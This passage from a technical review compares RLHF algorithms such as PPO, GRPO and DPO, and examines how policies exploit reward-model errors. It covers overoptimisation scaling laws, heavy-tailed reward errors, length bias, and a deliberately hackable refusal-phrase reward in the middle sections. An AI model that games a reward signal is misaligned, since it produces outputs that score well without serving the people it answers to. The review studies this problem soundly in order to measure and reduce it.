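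PPO had a better set-up in the RTO experiments, which trained Llama-3-8B on prompts from UltraFeedback. The PPO implementation normalised rewards and advantages and used a separate learning rate for the critic. RTO still led by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, after corrections for length and style. However, the two methods used different rewards. PPO used an eight-billion-parameter reward model, while RTO combined a one-billion-parameter reward model with token scores from a DPO model.

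A further experiment separates the value of the reward from its timing. RTO's developers kept the total reward for each response the same but paid it out at different points:

| When the reward arrives | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| At every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| At the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| At the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |

Another version of RTO kept the DPO scores at each token but subtracted their sum at the end, so that the total reward equalled the small reward model's score. This version scored 27.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and 19.2 on Arena-Hard, about as well as RTO. The DPO model therefore seems to help mainly by providing reward earlier rather than by scoring responses better.

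The choice of $\lambda$ may explain why timing matters so much. Both RTO and the PPO baseline used $\lambda=0.95$, which gives the final score little direct effect on tokens far from the end. Running PPO with $\lambda=1$ would be a useful and easy control.

RTO's developers used a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, for their test on TL;DR. GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's in 67 per cent of 100 comparisons, but it also preferred the supervised model's summaries to PPO's in 59 per cent. PPO had apparently failed to improve on the supervised model it started from, although Huang and colleagues showed that PPO can do well on this dataset. RTO's lead on TL;DR is therefore poor evidence that it beats a well-run PPO.

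The main argument for ReMax and PS-PPO is that they use fewer computational resources. ReMax saves memory by removing the critic. PS-PPO builds on methods that already lack a critic, and Hwang and Kim do not compare it with standard PPO. In their mathematics runs, with verifiable rewards, PS-PPO took 1.77 seconds per update, compared with 3.23 for DAPO. These times exclude generating the responses, which takes equally long for both methods. The advantage grew with response length. At a maximum of 4,096 tokens, PS-PPO took 2.39 seconds and DAPO took 7.78.

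PS-PPO and DAPO were about equally accurate with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PS-PPO solved 85.0 per cent of MATH500 and DAPO solved 85.2 per cent. PS-PPO led by 3.3 points on the 2025 AIME, but that test has only 30 problems, so the lead is one problem.

With learned rewards, PS-PPO was faster and used less memory than DAPO but scored lower. Hwang and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on HH prompts and on a task that rewards positive film reviews. PS-PPO reached an average reward of 7.85 in 4.4 hours with a peak memory of 46 GB, while DAPO reached 8.13 in 11.3 hours with a peak of 78 GB. A practitioner might accept the lower reward to save time and memory, but Hwang and Kim did not report KL divergence or a judge's preference for this comparison.

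### Google's benchmark of 17 algorithms

A benchmark by people who did not propose the winning method should be less biased towards it. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Google, completed more than 3,500 training runs for *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. An earlier workshop version, *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, covered 16 algorithms. The later paper gives the total as 17, though its table of win rates lists 18.

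All runs started from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned the task, either TL;DR or HH. On both tasks, the algorithms trained against a learned reward model of the same size. On TL;DR, Spangher and colleagues also tried a rule-based reward that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, a measure of overlap with a reference summary. That reward is not learned from preferences and does not check correctness, so only the runs with the learned reward model bear directly on RLHF.

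For the learned-reward runs, each trained model was compared with the supervised model on 200 prompts. A seven-billion-parameter judge produced one set of win rates, and a two-billion-parameter judge produced another. The table shows some of these win rates, in per cent.

| Algorithm | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 7B judge | TL;DR, 2B judge | HH, 2B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 | 65 | 63 |
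| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 | 66 | 64 |
| DPO, online version | 69 | 69 | 62 | 67 |
| IPO, a relative of DPO | 69 | 51 | 66 | 48 |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 | 60 | 62 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 | 54 | 57 |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 | 53 | 55 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 | 32 | 36 |

PPO ranked tenth of 18 on TL;DR and sixth on HH with both the larger and smaller judges, though with the larger judge it tied for sixth. GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline and online DPO did well on both tasks. The paper's abstract also lists IPO among the consistently best algorithms, but on HH it did no better than the supervised model.

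Spangher and colleagues' results fit poorly with their suggestion that PPO is over-regularised because it both limits each update and penalises distance from the reference policy. Actor-critic, which has a critic but no clipping, scored almost the same as PPO. GRPO, which has no critic but in its published form keeps both clipping and the reference penalty, had the highest score on TL;DR. A problem with the critic would explain these results better, though the benchmark did not isolate either cause.

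### What 200 prompts can show

If the judge is always right and a model wins half of its comparisons, the observed win rate over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 points either way.

Spangher and colleagues put their judge's accuracy at 70 per cent. If a judge is right with probability $a$ whichever model is better, and $p$ is the true win rate, the expected observed rate is

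$$q=a\,p+(1-a)(1-p).$$

The first term counts wins the judge labels correctly, and the second counts losses it labels as wins. For $a=0.7$ and a true win rate of 60 per cent, the result is $0.42+0.12=0.54$. The judge's errors reduce the margin above 50 per cent from 10 points to 4.

We can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$p=\frac{q-(1-a)}{2a-1}=\frac{q-0.3}{0.4}.$$

Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the margin of error by 2.5, from 7 points to about 17. PPO's 58 per cent on TL;DR becomes an estimated true rate of 70 per cent, with a range of 53 to 87 per cent.

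The correction assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and on every pair, which is probably not quite true. Under that assumption, a model that won every comparison would score only 70 per cent with this judge, yet GRPO scored 75 per cent. Sampling error could explain the difference. The judge may also be more accurate when one answer is clearly better, or it may share a bias with the reward model used to train the policy, possibly towards longer answers.

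Spangher and colleagues chose 200 prompts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, but that number is adequate only if the judge never errs. With a perfect judge, detecting a true win rate of 60 per cent with that reliability takes about 196 prompts. If the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, the expected measured win rate falls to 54 per cent, and the same test takes about 1,225 prompts.

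Comparing two algorithms with each other is harder still, because both win rates are uncertain. If we treat the win rates as independent, PPO's 11-point deficit to REINFORCE with a baseline on TL;DR is 2.3 standard errors, which would normally count as significant for one planned comparison. But the table compares PPO with 17 other algorithms, so about 3 standard errors is a safer threshold. Of all the leads over PPO on TL;DR and HH, only GRPO's 17-point lead on TL;DR exceeds it. Using the same prompts for every algorithm may make these gaps more precise than the calculation suggests, but the calculation also ignores differences between random seeds.

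### How well the benchmark tuned PPO

Each algorithm had three settings to tune, each with three values. For PPO these were the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the generated responses are. The grid left out $\lambda$, the clipping range and the number of steps per batch. Earlier ablations suggest that $\lambda$ in particular can make a large difference.

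PPO's best run on TL;DR with the learned reward used a temperature of 2, the highest value in the grid. A temperature of 2 flattens the distribution, turning odds of 9 to 1 between two tokens into 3 to 1. All the best REINFORCE runs used a temperature of 1. For most algorithms, including PPO on HH, the best learning rate was $10^{-7}$, the lowest value listed for the grid, so a lower one might have worked better.

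GRPO may also have had the advantage of more responses. Its grid included group sizes of 10, 20 and 50, and the best runs with learned rewards used 10 and 20. More responses per prompt give a better baseline and more training data. The benchmark gave each algorithm the same tuning budget, but it does not show how GRPO and PPO compare when they train on the same number of responses.

Spangher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say that tuning a single algorithm more thoroughly might give better results than their survey, and that a two-billion-parameter model may not behave like a larger one. They also warn that some runs earned high rewards by collapsing. One model, asked for a summary, repeated the fragment "increa" over and over. Since they used the reward and ROUGE to choose the best run for each algorithm, a flawed reward could have affected which runs entered the comparison.

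### Identical settings from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested whether algorithm rankings hold as models grow. Li's software contains 51 algorithms that share data handling, optimiser and evaluation code. In about 240 runs, Li trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The online methods received a verifiable reward, and the others used preference pairs drawn from the model's own answers instead of human choices. The study therefore concerns RLHF only indirectly.

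The results table shows the percentage of test problems each method solved. It doesn't include PPO, although the software does. The methods in the table closest to PPO are SGRPO (a version of GRPO with a token-level loss), GSPO and CISPO. The table also includes SimPO, a version of DPO that needs no reference model.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
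| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.9 | 39.6 | – | – |
| CISPO | 0.2 | 5.2 | – | – |

Among the supervised and preference methods, SimPO ranked last at sizes up to 3 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning fell from first at 1.5 and 3 billion to last at 7 billion. This reversal is a good reason to distrust rankings from small models. But Li ran none of the online methods at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking of PPO variants also changes at those sizes.

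Much of the reversal comes from the format of the answers, because the main score counts an answer only if it appears in a prescribed form. At 7 billion parameters, replacing this strict rule with a flexible one lowers SimPO's score by 4.9 points, to about 80.9, and raises that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9 points, to about 80.3. The gap between them shrinks from 9.4 points to 0.6. The strange drop at 3 billion parameters has the same cause, since the untrained model scored 62.9 per cent under the flexible rule.

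The switch from full training to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, could have been another cause, because Li used LoRA for all the 7-billion-parameter runs. Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways to check this, and the order of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and SimPO stayed the same. The check is partial because full training at 7 billion parameters did not fit on the available hardware.

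Li also compared DPO with 19 modified versions at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. None beat the original after a correction for 19 comparisons, and SimPO was significantly worse. The best, ORPO, led by 4.1 points with a p-value of 0.013, but the corrected threshold was 0.0026. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a version with the same spread would need a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected test. The experiment is good evidence against very large gains from changing the DPO loss, but it could easily miss a gain of 2 or 3 points.

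At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a harder test. With 5,000 problems and an accuracy near 27 per cent, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than the whole spread, so these scores cannot be used to rank the methods. All the models were trained on GSM8K, so the small spread on MATH may reflect how skills transfer between datasets as much as the difficulty of the test.

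Li ranks the choice of loss far below model size, with an effect of about 1 point. That figure can't apply to the online methods, because SGRPO beat GSPO by 18 points and CISPO by 53. The GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints after the first of three epochs, which could explain part of the gap.

Li's very low score for CISPO is more likely to reflect a fault or unsuitable settings than the merits of the method. CISPO solved fewer problems than the untrained model, between 73 and 85 per cent of its ratios hit the limits, and the software returned an invalid number for the KL divergence. By contrast, clipping affected less than 5 per cent of the loss in Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO runs. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, which also used verifiable rewards, CISPO beat GRPO on three models and failed only on the largest.

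Identical settings can also be unfair even when the software is correct. Clipping to a range of 0.8 to 1.2 limits the probability ratio of a single token fairly tightly. GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios in a response, so the same upper limit would let a 200-token response become about $7\times10^{15}$ times as likely. A shared learning rate causes a similar problem because methods that rescale their advantages need different step sizes. Holding every setting constant removes some differences between implementations, but finding the best algorithm requires tuning each one separately.

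Li discovered that, because of a software fault, many runs with different seeds had processed the data in the same order and produced identical results. After correcting the fault, Li repeated the supervised and preference runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion. The rankings held, but two seeds of DPO at 3 billion parameters gave a standard deviation of 2 points. The differences at 7 billion parameters still lack a proper estimate of variation between seeds.

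### Where the rankings conflict

| Comparison | One result | A conflicting result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO and GRPO | GRPO ahead on both tasks, with a learned reward (Spangher and colleagues) | PPO ahead, with a verifiable reward (*Logic-RL*) |
| PPO and DPO | DPO ahead on both tasks (Spangher and colleagues) | PPO slightly ahead on several benchmarks (Ivison and colleagues) |
| GRPO and CISPO | GRPO far ahead (Li) | CISPO ahead on three of four models (Mao and colleagues) |
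| GRPO and Dr. GRPO | GRPO slightly ahead with Qwen2.5-3B (Hwang and Kim) | Dr. GRPO ahead with Llama-3.1-8B (Hwang and Kim) |

*Logic-RL* (2025) trained a model on logic puzzles with checkable answers. Its ranking is a reason not to conclude that critics never help language models, but it can't overturn the results with learned rewards, because both the task and the reward differed. *Back to Basics* adds to the evidence against PPO in RLHF, though the doubts about its baseline described earlier still apply.

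The results on DPO conflict partly because the papers use the name for different methods. Ivison and colleagues used the usual offline version, which learns from stored preference pairs. Spangher and colleagues used an online version that collects new preferences during training, as did the P3O experiments. Like PPO, online DPO learns from the policy's current responses, which is one of PPO's main advantages. Its lead over PPO therefore doesn't contradict a finding that PPO beats offline DPO.

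The definitions of the algorithms can help explain a conflict in Hwang and Kim's results with learned rewards. Training Llama-3.1-8B on HH prompts raised its average reward from 4.71 to 7.12 with DAPO, 6.82 with Dr. GRPO, 6.36 with GRPO and 5.94 with RLOO. The gap of 0.88 between Dr. GRPO and RLOO is large, since RLOO improved on the starting model by only 1.23.

Yet the two methods compute almost the same advantage. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses, and Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group. For a group of $G$,

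$$r_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}r_j=\frac{G}{G-1}\Big(r_i-\frac1G\sum_j r_j\Big).$$

With eight responses per prompt, RLOO's advantages are Dr. GRPO's multiplied by 1.14. A small change in the learning rate would cancel that factor, so the difference in reward must come from something else, such as clipping, the treatment of the KL penalty, the way the loss averages over tokens or the number of updates. This difference is larger than the one between Dr. GRPO and GRPO, which do differ in how they scale advantages. A ranking of named algorithms can therefore reflect choices that readers can't identify from the names.

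## Whether higher reward and win rates mean better answers

Even a perfectly controlled comparison would rank algorithms by a reward model's score or a judge's verdict, and neither is the same as the quality of the answers. Most of the proofs have the same gap, because they take the learned reward $r$ as the goal. Let $r^*$ be a reward that describes people's preferences exactly, and let $\zeta=r-r^*$ be the reward model's error. If training turns the policy $\pi_0$ into $\pi$, then

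$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r^*]=\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]\big)-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\zeta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\zeta]\big).$$

The true gain is the measured gain minus the growth in the average error. That error tends to grow because training favours high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) uses Skalse and colleagues' 2022 definition, under which a pair of rewards is hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. This is very hard to avoid because, apart from trivial cases, the two rewards would have to put all policies in the same order (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026). The true reward can therefore fall even when the learned reward is guaranteed not to.

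### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in PPO in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for so many checkpoints would have cost too much, so they used a six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

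The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the change in the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b$ times that distance. The gain is back to zero at a distance $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. Any further training leaves the policy worse than it was at the start.

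The constant $a$ was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, and larger proxies had a smaller $b$. Small changes in $b$ have a large effect on the peak. With $a=1$, reducing $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, although it gained less.

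Most of these runs had no reference penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score did not measurably improve. The penalty acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on PPO's other settings. PPO's limit on each step also slowed the policy's drift from its starting point. This seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit reference penalty, but they could not explain why.

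They also found that PPO needs a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to produce the same change in gold score. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward, which weakens comparisons such as P3O's reward–KL curves.

Later studies found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, using GPT-4 win rates in place of gold scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a similar rise and fall when GRPO trains a model for legal reasoning.

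Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the true gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. At $p=1$, raising the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the largest useful KL divergence only from 8.7 to 13.3, and the limit on the gain by 24 per cent. The model is pessimistic in one respect, since a comparison reveals nothing about similar responses outside the data, whereas a neural reward model can generalise.

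Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0 per cent for $\log M$ and 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt M$. Extra comparisons therefore bring quickly diminishing returns, but the data barely distinguish the first two formulas. The experiments optimised with best-of-N and reweighted samples, so the result still needs testing with PPO and with human preferences.

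Their theory explains why true reward stops rising, but not why it then falls. The reward model in their proof is the best possible estimate from the data, and optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. The fall must have another cause, such as a reward model that extrapolates badly to unfamiliar responses.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty may offer no protection if a reward model's errors are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above $t$. The reward distribution is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ eventually shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c>0$. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference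 policy.

The proof raises the total probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$. Each of these responses scores more than $t$, so for large $t$ the change adds at least about $c$ to the expected reward. Its cost is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)}.$$

If $\bar F(t)=t^{-3}$, $c=10$ and $t$ is one million, the policy produces an extreme response once in 100,000 attempts. Its expected reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. For a light tail such as $\bar F(t)=e^{-t}$, the KL divergence for the same gain approaches 10 as $t$ grows.

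If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed but the true reward is not, some policies can make the penalised objective arbitrarily large while their true reward stays close to that of the reference policy. The objective then rises without the answers improving. The theorem shows only that these policies exist, so PPO may not find them.

The outcome is much better if the true reward $r^*$ and the error $\zeta$ are both light-tailed and independent of each other. The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}=e^{r^*/\beta}\,e^{\zeta/\beta}$. Because the two are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward, which rises as if there were no error. If both are standard normal, half of every gain in the learned reward is a gain in the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, weakening the penalty can raise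 the true reward indefinitely if it has no upper limit.

To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1 per cent of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

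This evidence suggests that the tails are light, but it covers only two reward models, and a stronger search might find higher scores. It also concerns the scores rather than the errors in them. Clipping the reward, as PPO-max does, prevents unlimited gains in reward even if the tails are heavy.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because the gold score should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiment if the errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors tend to have low true reward. Even errors that average zero at every level of true reward can stop the true reward from improving as the score rises. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The highest scores then come almost entirely from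 responses in that middle range with large errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward approaches 0 as the selected scores rise. It actually approaches 1, so it still levels off.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-documented error of this kind. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-7B with PPO on three datasets: questions answered with web sources (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and dialogue (RLCD). They grouped the responses by length, in 20-token bins, and measured how much the learned reward rose within each bin. They attributed the rest of the gain to the shift towards longer answers.

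They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scores a response only by how close its length is to a target. The win rates below are against the supervised model, with language models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
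| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

A reward that ignores content thus did about as well as one learned from preferences. The judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight responses from the supervised model gave answers of 141 tokens, compared with 118 for length-only PPO, but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from length-only PPO also reduced its win rate on RLCD from 64 to 51 per cent. The penalty may have kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition.

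Tripling the KL coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 to 120 tokens, but the resulting model won only 45 per cent of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Singhal and colleagues traced the bias towards long answers mainly to the reward models, whose scores correlated strongly with length. Changing only the policy optimiser is therefore unlikely to remove it.

Length-controlled win rates correct the evaluation for differences in answer length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Depending on whether GPT-4 was asked to be concise or verbose, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its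 corrected rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

That correlation describes rankings of 38 quite different models, so it does not show that the method can separate two PPO variants a few points apart. The correction also addresses only length. The CFPO results show the correction's value, since the clipped run led in raw win rate but trailed after the correction.

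Some newer judges and reward models favour shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that Gemini and Llama judges preferred padded answers, a Claude judge preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older DeBERTa reward model chose correct mathematical solutions 84 per cent of the time when they were verbose and 50 per cent when they were concise. A newer eight-billion-parameter model from AllenAI chose them 56 per cent of the time when they were verbose and 81 per cent when they were concise. Training against that model could make answers too short, so researchers need to measure the bias of each reward model and judge they use.

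### Variants designed for reward errors

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to steer training towards policies for which the reward model is accurate. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\gamma\,\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\gamma$ now sets the strength of the gradient penalty. The penalty favours flat optima, where small changes to the policy hardly change the reward. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error. The proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. It also offers no protection where the reward model is wrong over a broad, flat region.

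They tested the method on AlpacaFarm instructions with Qwen2.5 models, using GRPO without its normalisation terms. GPT-4.1 Nano served as the gold model, both supplying the preferences for the reward model and judging the final answers. The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
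| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

All the runs used early stopping based on the win rate in training. If the KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, the runs without it should have done equally well. The penalty therefore seems more useful here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, although the algorithm, models and tasks also differ.

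Reference resets worked better on TL;DR summaries, which were judged by an eight-billion-parameter gold model. They raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, but made no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the Pythia model, no fixed KL coefficient did as well as the resets. Repeated resets have the same exact optimum as a weaker KL penalty, so the path that training takes must also affect the result. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the benefit to flatter optima, because the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's error all fell late in each round.

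Distributionally robust PPO addresses a different failure, in which users' prompts differ from those in training. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, optimise the worst case over nearby prompt distributions:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mathcal{D}':\,\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal{D}',\mathcal{D})\le\rho} J_{\mathcal{D}'}(\pi).$$

Here $\mathrm{TV}$ is total variation, $\rho$ is now the largest allowed shift, and $J_{\mathcal{D}'}$ is the penalised objective on prompts from $\mathcal{D}'$. In each batch, the algorithm moves weight from the prompts with the highest values to those with the lowest. If four prompts have values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and $\rho=0.25$, their weights become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and the average falls from 2.5 to 1.75.

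The algorithm is guaranteed to come within $\Delta$ of the best worst-case value after about $\log(1/\Delta)$ iterations, with batches that grow roughly like $1/\Delta^4$. This guarantee applies to policies with fixed features trained with natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by its effect on the policy's probabilities. Mandal and colleagues instead ran PPO with reweighted rewards or advantages. The guarantee also assumes that every prompt in a batch keeps some minimum weight, but the worst case gives the best prompt zero weight once $\rho$ reaches one over the batch size, as in the example. Because the guarantee takes the reward as given, it protects against unfamiliar prompts but not against errors in the reward model.

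On two unfamiliar datasets, the gains were small. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and $\rho=0.1$, the score rose from 66.9 to 68.1 on HHH Alignment and from 59.9 to 61.6 on MT-Bench. At $\rho=0.2$, both scores were slightly below standard PPO's. A single run on RewardBench showed a larger gain in reasoning, from 45.9 to 55.9. One of seven subsets produced that gain, rising from 14.1 to 38.3 while the other six fell. RewardBench tests only whether the policy assigns a higher probability to the better of two stored answers, so it does not measure the quality of the answers the policy writes. The robust runs also used robustly trained reward models, so the results do not isolate the effect of the change to PPO.

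Other methods constrain a second score. *Safe RLHF* maximises a learned reward for helpfulness while keeping a learned cost for harm below a limit. If the cost model is accurate, this prevents the policy from exceeding the harm limit to become more helpful, but the policy can exploit errors in the cost model as well as in the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the reward model, building its score from a few non-negative factors and representing its uncertainty. Any PPO variant could train against such a model.

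### Which algorithms resist exploitation

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO under a deliberately bad reward, which gave a vision-language model 5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. A much larger model then judged how many outputs exploited the reward. Across model sizes, the rate was 48 to 53 per cent for GRPO and 67 to 68 per cent for RLOO. For DAPO, it fell from 67.2 per cent at two billion parameters to 45.5 per cent at eight billion.

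GRPO's normalisation may explain its lower refusal rate. If one response in a group of eight happens to use the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO but only 2.65 under GRPO. However, a policy that maximised this reward would refuse every time, so the lower rate could also reflect slower learning. At two billion parameters, GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward would show whether GRPO reduces exploitation of the reward or only delays it.

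Normalisation can also make exploitation worse, because it enlarges small reward differences as well as shrinking extreme ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that GRPO amplifies unreliable scores because it treats all scores in a group as equally reliable.

Little of this evidence comes from human judges. Google's benchmark and the recent comparisons of KLQ, DPPO and CFPO all used models as judges. A judge that shares the reward model's biases will count exploitation of those biases as improvement.

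### Claims that survive an imperfect reward model

Claims about computational efficiency, such as ReMax's lower memory use and PS-PPO's faster updates, do not depend on the reward model's accuracy. Proofs that a gradient estimate is unbiased also hold for any reward function, but the gradient being estimated is that of the learned reward, not of answer quality.

A convergence guarantee needs an extra term. If $\pi$ is within $\Delta$ of the highest possible learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is now the policy with the highest true reward, then

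$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]\;\le\;\Delta+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\zeta]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\zeta].$$

Better optimisation reduces $\Delta$ but can increase the reward model's error on the policy's responses. If the reward model overrates those responses by 0.5 more than it overrates the best policy's, reducing $\Delta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the bound only from 0.6 to 0.51. Xiong and colleagues' guarantees cover the error from learning the reward, but only under their assumptions about preferences and the true reward.

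A higher reward is, on its own, weak evidence that one variant gives better answers than another. The variant whose reward rises faster may just pass the peak in true reward sooner. DPPO's learned reward, for example, kept rising after step 150 while its AlpacaEval results got worse. A fairer test would choose each variant's best checkpoint on one set of prompts and compare the answers on another, using human judges or a judge that was not used to train the reward model.

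## Evidence from large training runs

Model developers' technical reports cover much larger runs than most academic comparisons, and some include human evaluations. They rarely compare two algorithms under equal conditions, so most show that a training recipe works without showing which parts of it matter.

### InstructGPT and Llama 2

According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Both figures include the effect of supervised fine-tuning. The comparison with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model is a better measure of what PPO added, and labellers preferred InstructGPT in 73.4 per cent of those cases. Labellers who had produced none of the training data ranked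 the models in much the same way as those who had.

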